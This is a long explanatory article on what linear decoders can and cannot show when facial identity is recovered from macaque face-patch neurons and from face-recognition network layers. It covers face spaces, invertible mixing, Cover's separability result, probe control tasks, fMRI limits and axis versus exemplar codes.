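# What linear decoding of faces from a neural network shows about the primate brain

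## Face patches, network layers and linear decoders

Linear decoding is a method for finding out what information a population of neurons carries about the outside world. An experimenter records the responses of many neurons to many images, then looks for a weighted sum of those responses that recovers some property of the image, such as whose face it shows. The same method works on an artificial neural network, a computer program made of many simple connected units. Researchers have used it to recover facial identity both from small regions of the macaque monkey's visual cortex and from the later stages of networks that recognise faces. These results are not enough to show whether the networks encode faces as the brain does. Dong, Sun and Hu (2019) asked roughly this question in *Face representation by deep learning* and reported agreement at a "coarse-grained" level and discrepancies at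 a "finer-grained" one. Interpreting that agreement requires some anatomy and a little algebra.

### The macaque face patches

Inferotemporal cortex is a large region of the primate temporal lobe that supports object recognition. Functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow, shows six small regions along the macaque temporal lobe that respond more to faces than to other objects. These are called face patches. The three most relevant here are ML (middle lateral), AL (anterior lateral) and AM (anterior medial), ordered from the middle of the lobe towards its front. Another patch, MF (middle fundus), responds so much like ML that recordings from the two are combined in the work described below.

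Most claims about the order of these patches go back to Freiwald and Tsao (2010), in *Functional Compartmentalization and Viewpoint Generalization Within the Macaque Face-Processing System*. They recorded single cells in two monkeys, first showing 128 images from eight categories, including human faces. By their criterion, 97% of the visually responsive cells in ML and MF were face-selective, compared with 86% in AL and 89% in AM. They then showed 200 photographs of 25 people, each in eight head orientations, including the back of the head. This set separates a cell's sensitivity to the person from its sensitivity to the view, and responses to it differed sharply between patches.

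ML cells were view-specific. A cell might respond to left profiles and hardly at all to right ones. Many AL cells had mirror-symmetric tuning, meaning they responded to both profiles. Of 215 AL cells, 92 fired at least twice as strongly to one of the full profiles as to frontal faces, and their response to the opposite profile averaged 92% of their response to the preferred one. View mattered much less in AM. The pattern of activity across cells for one person in left profile was closer to the pattern for the same person looking up than to the pattern for somebody else in left profile. The share of cells whose responses varied significantly with identity rose from 19% in ML and MF to 45% in AL and 73% in AM.

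Response times also fit this order. Cells responded after 88 milliseconds on average in ML and MF, 104 in AL and 124 in AM, which Freiwald and Tsao took as evidence that signals reach AM mostly through AL. But the connections are more complex than a strict relay. In the same recordings, view-tolerant identity information built up in AL and AM over the course of the response, which suggests that signals loop within and between patches. *Bidirectional and parallel relationships in macaque face circuit revealed by fMRI*, a later study that combined imaging with drug inactivation, found that the patches also run in parallel, with ML and AL on one line and MF and its anterior neighbour on another. It is safest to treat ML, AL and AM as an order of increasing tolerance to changes in view, without assuming how the patches are connected.

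### Units, layers and training

Each unit of an artificial network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to produce its response. Units at the same stage of processing make up a layer, and the responses of one layer are the inputs to the next. The networks that researchers compare with face patches are mostly convolutional. Raman and Hosoya (2020) describe the usual operations in *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing areas*. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in the image. The function ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*) then sets negative results to zero. Pooling keeps only the largest value within a neighbourhood, so a small shift of the image changes the output little. After several such layers, a unit's response depends on a large part of the image,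 and in the last few layers, which are "fully connected", it depends on the whole image.

These operations have rough counterparts in visual cortex, and early research on cortex inspired them. The network's design therefore makes it resemble the brain in some ways even before training.

Training sets the network's weights. For each of a very large number of photographs, the network produces a probability for each person on a fixed list. The training procedure computes an error, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right person, and changes every weight slightly to reduce it. Raman and Hosoya trained a seven-layer network on millions of images of 2,622 people, after which it named the person correctly in about 73% of images held back from training. The same procedure produces an object-recognition network if the list contains categories such as chairs and dogs instead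 of people, and neither network's error depends on data from neurons.

The network ends in a classifying layer with one unit per person, and each unit first takes a weighted sum of the responses in the layer below. Training thus pushes the layer below towards responses from which a weighted sum can tell the training identities apart. Linear decoding of identity late in a face-recognition network is therefore close to what the network was trained to support, and it is informative mainly when it also works for people, or properties of faces, that were never labelled in training.

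Comparisons with the brain use the layers before the classifying layer. Dong and colleagues define a layer's face representation as the set of its units' responses. For one image, this is a list of numbers, used in the analysis as a list of firing rates from recorded cells would be. The layers seem to parallel the face patches because in Raman and Hosoya's network, too, the middle layers were largely view-specific and the top layer much less so.

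### Decoders and encoding models

Let *r*ₙ be the response of the *n*th cell or unit to an image, and *f*ⱼ the *j*th property of that image. A linear decoder estimates the property from the responses:

$$\hat f_j = c_{j0} + \sum_{n=1}^{N} c_{jn}\, r_n$$

An encoding model goes the other way and predicts each response from the properties. In its linear form it is

$$\hat r_n = b_n + \sum_{j=1}^{J} s_{nj}\, f_j$$

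The experimenter fits the constants *c*, *b* and *s* to data. When the property is a label rather than a quantity, the decoder computes one sum per label and picks the largest, or compares a single sum with a threshold. People who study artificial networks use the same tool and call it a "probe", as *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out. Encoding models often add a nonlinear step after the sum; the axis code, the leading account of single face cells, has this form.

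A decoder has one weight for every cell, so it can fit chance patterns in the data, and a fair test uses images left out of the fitting. In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Chang and Tsao (2017) recorded 205 cells, 106 in ML and MF and 99 in AM, while monkeys looked at 2,000 faces. They fitted the decoder on 1,999 faces, used it to predict the properties of the remaining face, and repeated this with each face left out in turn.

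A more elaborate decoder would recover more information than a weighted sum. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, justify the weighted sum as something a single neuron could compute. If a linear decoder succeeds, a neuron that received enough of the same responses could read the information off directly, and in that sense the information is "explicit". In the retina, any two different pictures produce different responses, so in a loose sense the information is all there, but the responses to different categories are too entangled for a weighted sum to separate.

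### Building a face space

The values of the properties *f*ⱼ in the formulas come from a face space, in which each face is a point. Most of this work uses a space with 50 dimensions, and Chang and Tsao built theirs from frontal photographs of 200 people.

They marked 58 landmarks by hand on each photograph, covering the outline of the face and its internal features. The normalised horizontal and vertical positions of these landmarks give 116 numbers that describe the *shape* of the face. Averaging over the 200 faces gives a mean shape. They then warped every photograph smoothly until its landmarks matched those of the mean shape. The eyes and mouth are in the same place in every warped picture, so the remaining differences are in light and dark, such as eye colour or skin tone. The intensities of the 17,304 pixels in a warped picture describe the *appearance* of the face.

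Both lists are far too long to work with, and their entries are heavily correlated. Principal components analysis shortens them. It finds the direction along which the 200 faces vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Keeping 25 directions, one can approximate any list *x* as

$$x \approx \bar x + \sum_{k=1}^{25} f_k\, u_k$$

where $\bar x$ is the average over the faces, the $u_k$ are the directions and the $f_k$ are the coordinates of this particular face. Doing this once for shape and once for appearance gives 25 + 25 coordinates, with the average face at the origin. The recipe also runs backwards. Any 50 numbers specify a picture: build the appearance on the mean shape, then warp it to the required landmarks. Chang and Tsao generated their 2,000 test faces in this way, from coordinates drawn at random. The dimensions seldom match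 anything with a name; the first shape dimension alters the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes together.

A point in this space describes a picture of a face rather than a person, so a person's point changes when they smile or turn their head. Chang and Tsao used neutral frontal faces in their main experiment so that different points corresponded to different individuals. For profiles, they built a second space and matched its coordinates to the first by regression. Dong and colleagues followed the same procedure with 68 automatically placed landmarks and other collections of photographs, which included faces turned to the side, so their coordinates partly capture head pose. "The 50-dimensional face space" refers to a procedure, and the axes it produces depend on the photographs used.

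### Three tasks that go by the name of decoding faces

*Detection* means telling faces from other objects. A single unit that responds to every face and to nothing else would be enough for detection but useless for telling people apart. The brain could also do the two in separate steps. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* describes a theory in which the brain first decides whether an image is a face and only then processes its details.

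*Identification* means telling one person from another, usually by choosing from a fixed list. It can succeed with few neurons. In *The impact of stimulus size and orientation on individual face coding*, a decoder using 57 ML neurons performed above chance at identifying which of 12 human faces the monkey was seeing, whether the faces were upright or inverted.

*Coordinate recovery* means estimating where a face lies in face space, including a face that was absent from the fitting. It is more demanding than identification, and its output can also be used to identify faces. Chang and Tsao compared the recovered coordinates of a face with the true coordinates of 40 candidates and chose the nearest. Using all 205 cells, they chose correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. They also converted the coordinates back into pictures and asked 78 people which of two faces each picture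 resembled more. People chose the correct face in 88% of trials. Each candidate in the 40-face test was a single frontal image, so the 75% measures how finely the cells distinguish faces, not how well they support recognition across views.

Being able to identify faces from a population's responses does not mean that their coordinates in a face space can be decoded too. If each cell responded to only one familiar person, a weighted sum of the responses could identify any of those people. But no cell would respond to a stranger's face, so the decoder would have nothing from which to estimate its coordinates. Good identification is therefore weak evidence that a population encodes a face space, and good face detection is no evidence of it.

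### Three readings of "encodes faces as the brain does"

Suppose a linear decoder recovers face-space coordinates equally well from AM and from a late layer of a network. The claim that the network encodes faces as the brain does could then mean any of the following:

- **Same information:** what a weighted sum can recover from one system, a weighted sum can recover from the other.
- **Same form:** the information is also spread over individual units as it is over individual cells, with similar tuning and similar geometry.
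- **Same process:** the two systems also compute the information by corresponding steps and put it to corresponding use.

Successful decoding bears directly only on the claim of same information, and a short piece of algebra shows why it leaves form open. Suppose a population's responses form a vector *r* and the decoder is $\hat f = Wr + c$. Mixing those responses with any invertible matrix *M* gives a second population, $r' = Mr$, and the decoder $\hat f = WM^{-1}r' + c$ gives exactly the same output. Decoding accuracy is therefore unchanged, even though every response may have changed its tuning. For example, a cell that was tuned to one dimension of face space may now be tuned to a mixture of twenty. In real data the outputs can differ a little, since cells are noisy and an electrode samples only some of them, but fitting the weights compensates for most differences in arrangement. Learning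 about form requires looking at the responses themselves or restricting what the fitting may do.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas write that decoding reveals "the products, not the process of brain computation". A standard convolutional network reaches its late layers in a single forward pass, while the face patches are connected in loops, yet the two systems could in principle end with the same coordinates in the same form. Decoding also doesn't show whether the brain uses the information, because the experimenter fits the decoder's weights. According to *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018), saying that a region represents some content means claiming both that the content is present and that it serves to inform the regions that receive the signals. A decoder fitted to AM shows that a downstream neuron could read identity there with a weighted sum, but finding out whether any neuron does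 so takes a different kind of experiment.

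## What a linear decoder can and cannot show

### From responses to a score

A linear decoder's score depends on choices that the formula for a weighted sum doesn't specify, especially which images the experimenter holds out for testing. For example, *Studying Conscious and Unconscious Vision with fMRI*, a doctoral thesis by Dubois (2013), reanalysed Freiwald and Tsao's recordings of responses to 200 pictures (25 people in eight orientations). Dubois used every well-isolated cell that had responded to at least three showings of each picture, which gave him 68 cells in ML and MF, 105 in AL and 159 in AM. To calculate a cell's response, he took its firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared, subtracted the rate in the first 50 milliseconds, and divided by the cell's largest response. The electrode could pick up only two or three cells at once, so he assembled each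 population from different sessions and different monkeys.

Each showing of a picture then gives one list of numbers and one label, the person's identity. Dubois trained a linear classifier on two of the three showings of every picture and tested it on the third, repeating this so that each showing served once as the test. To estimate chance accuracy, he ran the same procedure 1,000 times with shuffled labels. The classifier decoded identity above chance in every patch, and its accuracy rose from ML and MF to AM. Some of that rise may reflect the number of cells sampled, which increases in the same order.

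The classifier was trained on responses to every picture in this test. A good score therefore shows that the cells respond reliably enough to tell pictures apart, but the classifier could score well even if the responses to two pictures of the same person had nothing in common. A review of the human evidence, *The neural mechanisms for the recognition of face identity in humans*, calls a specific image of a face a "face token" and separates the ability to distinguish tokens of different people from the ability to recognise that two different tokens show the same person. Testing the second ability requires holding out whole pictures, for example by fitting the classifier on seven orientations and testing it on the eighth.

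Decoding new people is harder still, because a classifier with one weighted sum per person has no sum for a stranger. The experimenter needs a task that does not depend on a fixed list of people, such as coordinate recovery or verification. Dong and colleagues used verification, which measures the distance between the response lists for two pictures and labels them "same person" if that distance falls below a threshold. The threshold comes from other pairs, so neither person needs to have appeared before. Two studies can both report that they decoded identity even if one tested a repeated photograph and the other tested strangers.

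### Decoding after mixing

None of these tests is sensitive to which unit carries which piece of information, because new weights can undo any invertible mixing of the units. Two units are enough to see what this hides. Let *w* be the width of a face and *d* the distance between its eyes, both measured from the average face. In a "separate" system, one unit responds with *w* and the other with *d*. In a "mixed" system, one unit responds with the sum *w* + *d* and the other with the difference *w* − *d*. (Firing rates cannot be negative, but a constant added to every response fixes that, and the decoder can subtract it again.)

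| Face | *w* | *d* | Separate system | Mixed system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 2, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Q | 1 | 2 | 1, 2 | 3, −1 |

A decoder for the separate system copies the two responses. For the mixed system, it takes half the sum of the responses to get the width and half their difference to get the eye distance. Both decoders are exact for every face, but the units behave differently. The sum unit responds identically to P and Q, while both units of the separate system distinguish them. If damage removed the width unit, the separate system would lose width completely but keep eye distance, whereas the mixed system could no longer give either measurement exactly if it lost its sum unit.

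The mixing in this example preserves the geometry, because it stretches the distance between any two faces by the same factor, √2, but other invertible mixings don't. For example, if the two units respond with *w* + *d* and *w* + 1.1*d*, a face one unit wider than average and a face with eyes one unit farther apart than average are only 0.1 apart, compared with 1.41 in the separate system. A decoder can still recover the eye distance exactly, by subtracting the first response from the second and multiplying by ten.

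That multiplication by ten amplifies any noise in the responses. If each response carries independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the separate system gives the eye distance with an error of 0.1, while the nearly parallel pair gives it with an error of about 1.4. So the invariance is exact only when the responses have no noise, or when the noise passes through the same mixing as the signal. A real decoding score does reflect how far the information stands out from the noise. But it still cannot distinguish the separate system from the sum-and-difference one, because their errors differ only by a constant factor that larger responses or more cells would offset.

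*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) makes the role of the decoder explicit by building on a measure called usable information. This is how much a population's responses reduce uncertainty about a property when the decoder must come from a given family of predictors. For a linear decoder like the one used here, that family contains only weighted sums.

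Two systems with the same information about an image must have the same information about anything computed from that image, but the reverse doesn't hold. Two systems can preserve a face's identity equally well and differ in what else they preserve. For example, a network layer might retain the direction of the lighting while a face patch discards it, and comparing how well identity can be decoded from each would not reveal the difference. A decoding match can therefore show, at most, that two systems have the same information about the property the experimenter decoded.

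### How easily random labels can be separated

Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how often a weighted sum can fit labels that mean nothing. Take *P* points in *N* dimensions, one point per image and one dimension per unit, and consider all the ways of dividing them into two classes. The number of divisions that a weighted sum can produce, by giving one class positive values and the other negative values, is

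$$C(P,N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}$$

The formula requires the points to be in general position, which means roughly that they have no special alignments, such as three points on one line through the origin. When *P* is no larger than *N*, the sum includes every term of the binomial expansion and the total is 2^*P*, the number of all possible divisions.

A fully connected layer often has 4,096 units. With that many units, a linear decoder can separate 2,000 images in general position under all 2^2000 possible two-class labellings, including random ones. The share of separable labellings falls to half when the number of images reaches twice the number of units, and it drops quickly beyond that. For Chang and Tsao's 205 cells and 2,000 faces, practically no random labelling is separable. A perfect fit to the images used to fit the decoder would therefore be remarkable for those cells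 but is guaranteed for the network layer.

Real responses may not be in general position. Chang and Tsao generated each artificial face from 50 numbers. If every unit's response were exactly a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant, all 2,000 response lists would lie in a space of at most 51 dimensions, however many units the layer had. Random labels would then be almost impossible to separate. Nonlinear responses spread the points over more dimensions and make random labels easier to fit, so success with random labels partly depends on how many dimensions the responses occupy.

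Held-out testing solves the basic problem. A decoder that has perfectly fitted coin-toss labels will score at chance on new images, because the labels contain no rule that carries over. But this works only if the test images are new in the respect that matters. In the thesis experiment, telling one person's eight pictures from another's meant separating 16 pictures in the 159 dimensions of the AM responses. Cover's result shows that a linear decoder can separate any grouping of 16 pictures in general position in that space. If the test consists of repeats of the same pictures and the cells are reliable, a decoder trained on an arbitrary grouping could also score well.

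Holding out images for testing also does not remove a confound that runs through the whole collection. Dubois noticed that the photographs of one man were clearly brighter than the others. A decoder can learn to identify him by brightness from the fitting images and still be right on the test images. The same applies if each person's photographs share a background, a camera or a hairstyle.

### Pixels, edges and untrained networks

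To find out what a layer or a face patch adds, one can fit the same decoder to something simpler and test it on the same held-out images. The simplest alternative is the picture itself. The construction of the face space gives a reason to expect pixels to do well. Principal components analysis obtains each appearance coordinate from the warped picture *x* by

$$f_k = u_k \cdot (x - \bar x)$$

when the directions *u*ₖ have length one. This is already a linear decoder applied to pixels. In the final picture the landmarks have moved, so the relation is no longer exact, but for frontal faces with the eyes and mouth in similar places much of it should survive. Recovering appearance coordinates from a late network layer is informative to the extent that the layer does better than the pixels, or goes on working when the head turns and the pixels fail.

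Edge filters are a stronger comparison. A Gabor filter responds to light and dark stripes of one width and orientation in a small part of the image, and a set of these filters approximates cells in primary visual cortex (V1), the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. Dubois applied filters at 17 scales and four orientations to his pictures, and the bright man stood out from the other people even in their output. He used this model to correct for low-level differences when he compared the cells with brain scans, but he called the correction a hack because real V1 is more complicated.

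In *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses*, Carlin and Kriegeskorte (2017) directly compared edge filters with face-space models. They scanned ten people watching animations of 12 computer-generated faces, each in left and right half profile, and examined the fusiform face area, a face-selective region of the human brain. A model whose units respond more strongly along a preferred direction of face space predicted the differences between response patterns better than a model whose units prefer particular faces. The edge filters performed about as well as the better face-space model, even though the experimenters had adjusted the animations to equalise their low-level properties. Activity in early visual cortex also distinguished individual faces.

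This does not mean the fusiform face area is an edge detector. Carlin and Kriegeskorte fitted the filter weights to the data, and their best models also had to account for the fact that each scan measurement averages many cells, which blurs differences between codes. The regions differed somewhat when the view changed. In the fusiform face area, faces further from the average were easier to tell apart even across a change in view, whereas in early visual cortex that advantage appeared only within a view, so a comparison restricted to one view would have missed the difference.

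Separating identities across views does not require a deep network. In *View-tuned and view-invariant face encoding in IT cortex*, Nam, Sato and colleagues (2021) recorded from 190 sites in anterior inferotemporal cortex of three macaques and used a shallow model to predict the responses of the 88 reliable face-selective sites. The model described fragments of natural photographs by four edge orientations and three colours, and predicted a site's response from how closely any part of the image resembled the fragment chosen for that site. One site's best fragment came from a picture of a red snack box. On images not used for fitting, predicted and actual responses correlated at 0.51 on average, compared with 0.65 for the repeatability of the responses. When Nam and colleagues combined the features fitted to the view-tuned sites, they could separate one person's faces from other people's across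 views. They had selected these features from a very large collection to match the neural data, so the test is more generous to simple features than one using an off-the-shelf filter bank.

Another comparison is with an untrained network, which has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights. If faces can still be decoded from it, that decoding comes from the images and the architecture, and only the improvement after training can count as an effect of learning to recognise faces. Decoding from an untrained network may well be more accurate than decoding from raw pixels, because random nonlinear units spread images over more dimensions, and Cover's result implies that this makes them easier to separate.

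The conclusion depends on which simple baseline the network layer is compared with, since a weak one is easy to beat. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses linear probes to look for test material that a language model has already seen. One of the controls it requires is the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of items being compared. The equivalent for faces would be the best decoder available from pixels and edges, tuned as much as the network layer's decoder.

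### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The simplest shuffled-label test assigns labels at random and should produce chance performance on new images. Researchers who probe language networks often use a more demanding version. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, started from the observation that a probe can learn a task by itself. A probe meant to find parts of speech in a network's responses may only be memorising which words are usually verbs. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that connects "walk" with "verb" without using any information about the word's role in the sentence.

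Hewitt and Liang therefore gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. Since the same words recur in the held-out sentences, a probe that has memorised the tags can do well on this control task. They called the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control *selectivity*. For one layer of ELMo, a language network, they found the following:

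| Probe | Real tags, % correct | Random tags, % correct | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes perform about equally well on the real task, but the large nonlinear probe learns arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% is poor evidence about the network. The linear probe learns random tags less well, but still scores a substantial 71.2% on them. The control also changed the ranking of layers, because ELMo's next layer had a slightly lower score on the real tags, 96.6%, but a higher selectivity, 31.4. Similar caution applies when facial identity decodes better from a lower layer of a network than from a higher one.

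The right control for faces depends on the claim. To test whether a layer encodes a property that many people share, such as a wide face, the control should give each person a random value and keep it the same across all their photographs. To test whether AM recognises people across views, the control should sort the 200 pictures into 25 arbitrary groups of eight, with all repeats of a picture in the same group. The decoder could then memorise pictures just as it could in the real task, but it could not use what a person's pictures have in common.

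More recent work designs the shuffle to control for the most likely shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes separated language models' successful internal states from failed ones, but success was more common at some positions than at others, so the probes could have relied on position. The paper therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For faces, one could shuffle identities only among pictures with the same head orientation and similar brightness. *Refit the Probe* (2026) found a very clear gap between real and control probes on a task of tracking whether a count is odd or even. The control probes scored between 0.498 and 0.502, where guessing gives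 0.5, and the real probes scored at least 0.9997.

Selectivity is hard to interpret because accuracy on the control task depends on the network as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe could learn random tags, since the network had never seen them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested that assumption by running the control task on an untrained model, and accuracy on the random tags fell substantially for all three probing methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the property and low selectivity as leaving the question open. A face layer that marks each person very distinctly would make random labels for people easier to learn, so its selectivity could fall because it represents identity well. It seems wiser to report accuracy on both the real and control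 tasks than to rely on the difference.

### When decoding fails

Decoding can fail because of the decoder or the measurement. A weighted sum cannot recover every property. In the two-unit example, no weighted sum of *w* and *d* can pick out the faces for which both are above average or both are below, even though the two responses determine which faces these are. Fitting a modest nonlinear decoder as well is a useful check for this limitation.

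Measurement is the more serious difficulty for comparisons with the brain. *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI* (Dubois, de Berker and Tsao, 2015) compared decoding from individual cells with decoding from fMRI patterns in the same face patches. According to Neuroskeptic's blog post on the study, *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*, the pictures showed five men from five viewpoints. The cell recordings came from four monkeys and the scans from five, with only one monkey in both groups. Viewpoint could be decoded from the scans in all the patches, in agreement with the cell recordings. Identity could not be decoded from the scans, even though cells in the anterior patches carried it very strongly.

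In the earlier version in the thesis, which used two scanned monkeys and the faces of four men, cell recordings and scans gave similar results on viewpoint. In AL, the decoder confused left profiles with right profiles with both kinds of data. In AM, however, it identified the men almost perfectly from 159 cells but no better than chance from the scans. Dubois changed the patch boundaries and the method of selecting measurements, but the result did not improve. Identity seemed to be decodable from the scans in the more posterior patches of one monkey, but the man the decoder recognised there was the bright one. Decoding from the scans therefore missed identity information that was present in AM, and elsewhere picked up a difference in brightness that could be mistaken for identity.

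Poor signal is unlikely to explain the failure, because the scans of AM in one monkey were about as clean as the scans of ML, MF and AL in the other, where viewpoint decoding had worked. The arrangement of the cells is a better explanation. In AL, cells within a millimetre of each other tended to prefer the same viewpoint but not the same identity. Each fMRI measurement in this experiment covered a block of tissue a millimetre across and roughly averaged the activity of the many cells in it. If one cell responds more to wide faces and its neighbour responds equally more to narrow ones, their average doesn't change with face width. Unlike the mixing in the two-unit example, averaging can't be inverted, so no choice of weights can recover the information.

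fMRI is not always blind to identity. Two weeks after that study appeared, Axelrod and Yovel (2015), in *Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area*, reported decoding the identity of famous people from human scans. The outcome probably depends on the species, the faces and how cells with similar preferences are arranged. What a null result supports is narrow: the decoder did not find the property in this measurement. It can't be used to argue that a face patch lacks something that a network layer has, unless the same measurement has detected comparable information elsewhere.

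### From a shared result to a shared mechanism

Dong and colleagues begin by asking whether networks represent faces as monkey cortex does, and then restate the question "more specifically" as whether a linear model in face space can describe the units' responses. The second question is much easier to answer, and a yes to it does not settle the first. They also went beyond linear decoding and tested a more specific model of face cells.

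In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) find this kind of step throughout computational neuroscience. The usual argument is that if a model correlates with human data, then it does what humans do, and since this model correlates, it does what humans do. The argument is valid, but they maintain that nobody really believes the first premise. Very different mechanisms can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) repeats their example of two clocks that look the same from outside, one digital and one analogue. Knowing how the digital clock works would not justify a conclusion about how the analogue one works.

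The converse premise is more believable. If a network and a face patch share a mechanism, identity should be decodable from both. But concluding from successful decoding that they share a mechanism is then the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Guest and Martin add that researchers seldom make the valid reverse argument, which rejects a model when its prediction fails. For example, tiny changes to a photograph can make a network label a panda as a gibbon, and researchers usually respond by modifying the network or its training.

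Scientific inference is rarely deductive, as Guest and Martin acknowledge, and an invalid deduction can still be reasonable evidence. Its strength depends on how much more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under the other. In Bayes' rule, with *D* for successful decoding and *M* for a shared mechanism,

$$\frac{P(M\mid D)}{P(\text{not }M\mid D)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not }M)} \times \frac{P(D\mid M)}{P(D\mid \text{not }M)}$$

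The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the initial probability of a shared mechanism is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that decoding would succeed with probability 0.95 if the mechanism were shared and 0.80 if it were not. The second probability is high because training on face recognition tends to make identities linearly separable in almost any capable network. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, and successful decoding raises the probability of a shared mechanism from 20% to only 23%. If a network would pass a stricter test with probability 0.60 when the mechanism is shared and 0.10 when it is not, passing that test would raise the probability from 20% to 60%.

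Repeating the weak test on more networks trained to name faces adds limited evidence, because their successes are not independent. The networks may all succeed because they share a training task, whether or not they resemble the brain. Six independent successes, each with a ratio of 1.19, would raise the probability from 20% to about 41%, but six successes from these networks would raise it by less.

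The same calculation shows why some failed decodes are more informative than others. With the numbers above, a failure would have a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.20 and reduce the probability of a shared mechanism from 20% to about 6%, provided that the measurement could be trusted. For scans like those in the face-patch study, suppose that identity decoding succeeds 15% of the time when the cells carry identity and 5% of the time, by chance, when they don't. A failure then reduces the probability that the information is present only from 50% to about 47%.

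Successful decoding is very strong evidence for a more modest hypothesis, that the face cells' responses contain information about faces that a simple readout, a weighted sum, can use. Without such information, Chang and Tsao's decoder would almost never have identified left-out faces as far above chance as it did. The result establishes this for faces like those in the test.

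## How macaque face cells encode identity

Chang and Tsao decoded faces from recordings that also show how a single cell's response changes with a face's position in face space. This relationship is evidence about how the cells encode faces.

### Finding a cell's axis

The monkeys saw each of the 2,000 synthetic faces three to five times, for 150 milliseconds at a time, with a grey screen in between. For each of the 205 cells, Chang and Tsao counted the spikes between 50 and 300 milliseconds after a face appeared. They then computed the cell's spike-triggered average (STA), which is the average of the faces' coordinates with each face weighted by the cell's response to it. If *r*ᵢ is the response to face *i* and *f*ᵢⱼ is that face's *j*th coordinate, then

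$$\text{STA}_j = \frac{\sum_i r_i\, f_{ij}}{\sum_i r_i}$$

If a cell responds more strongly to wide, dark faces, its spike-triggered average (STA) points from the average face, at the origin, towards wide, dark ones. A cell that responded equally to every face would have an STA at the origin.

Cells were significantly tuned to about six of the 50 dimensions on average, with a range of 0 to 17. In ML and MF, most STAs were longer in the shape dimensions, and in AM most were longer in the appearance dimensions. This fits AM's greater view tolerance, because turning the head slightly moves the landmarks much more than it changes skin tone or eye colour. Cells' preferences for shape or appearance were also reliable, with a correlation of 0.89 between the values Chang and Tsao computed from two separate halves of the faces.

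They next sorted the faces by their position along each cell's STA. Responses rose steadily from one extreme of face space to the other, with an intermediate response to the average face. *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe* (Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone, 2009) had already reported this pattern for geometric features in the middle face patch.

### How the faces were sampled and scaled

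How well the STA estimates a cell's axis depends on the faces shown. Chang and Tsao drew each coordinate from a Gaussian distribution whose variance was proportional to that coordinate's variance among the 200 photographed people, so the first few dimensions varied much more than the last few. Chang and Tsao removed the remaining correlations between dimensions, then multiplied all the shape coordinates by one constant and all the appearance coordinates by another, so that the variances in each group summed to 0.5. Some such scaling is necessary before comparing shape with appearance, because landmark positions and pixel intensities have different units. But because the 25 dimensions in each group were multiplied by the same constant, their variances remained unequal.

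A short calculation shows the consequence. Suppose a cell is exactly linear, with $r_i = b + \sum_j s_j f_{ij}$, and that the coordinates average zero and are uncorrelated. Then

$$\text{STA}_j = \frac{s_j\, \sigma_j^2}{b}$$

where $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of the *j*th coordinate. The STA is the cell's true set of weights with each weight multiplied by a variance, so it leans towards the dimensions that varied most. If a cell gives equal weight to two dimensions and one has four times the variance of the other, the STA points 31 degrees away from the true axis.

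Chang and Tsao avoided this problem when they predicted firing rates by fitting all 50 weights freely. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (She, Benna and colleagues, 2024) also defines a cell's axis by the coefficients of a linear equation for its response. Dong and colleagues, by contrast, fixed each network unit's axis to its STA and fitted only a curve along it, so the spread of their face coordinates affects whether their version of the axis model could have fitted the unit's responses.

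### Axes and exemplars

The main rival to the axis code is an exemplar code, in which each cell responds according to how close a face is to one stored face, its exemplar. For a face with coordinates *f*, the two codes are

$$r = g(s \cdot f) \qquad\text{and}\qquad r = h(\lVert f - e \rVert)$$

where *s* is the cell's axis, *e* is its exemplar, *g* is a curve that is free to bend, and *h* falls as the distance grows. Many models of object recognition assume exemplars, and some AM cells seem to fit the idea well. They respond to only a few of the people shown, whichever way those people are facing.

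A response that ramps up along a cell's spike-triggered average (STA) does not distinguish an axis code from an exemplar code, because a cell tuned to an exemplar near the edge of face space would also respond more strongly in that direction.

Nor can linear decoding. Take a set of exemplar cells whose responses fall with the squared distance from their exemplars. The response of the *n*th cell is

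$$r_n = a - \lVert f - e_n \rVert^2 = a - \lVert e_n \rVert^2 + 2\, e_n \cdot f - \lVert f \rVert^2$$

The last term is the same for every cell, so subtracting one cell's response from another's removes it. What remains is a weighted sum of the face's coordinates plus a constant. Without noise, 51 such cells with suitably varied exemplars are enough for a linear decoder to recover all 50 coordinates of any face, including a stranger's. (The cells described earlier, each of which responded to one familiar person and nobody else, fail at this only because their tuning is so narrow that a stranger produces no responses to subtract.)

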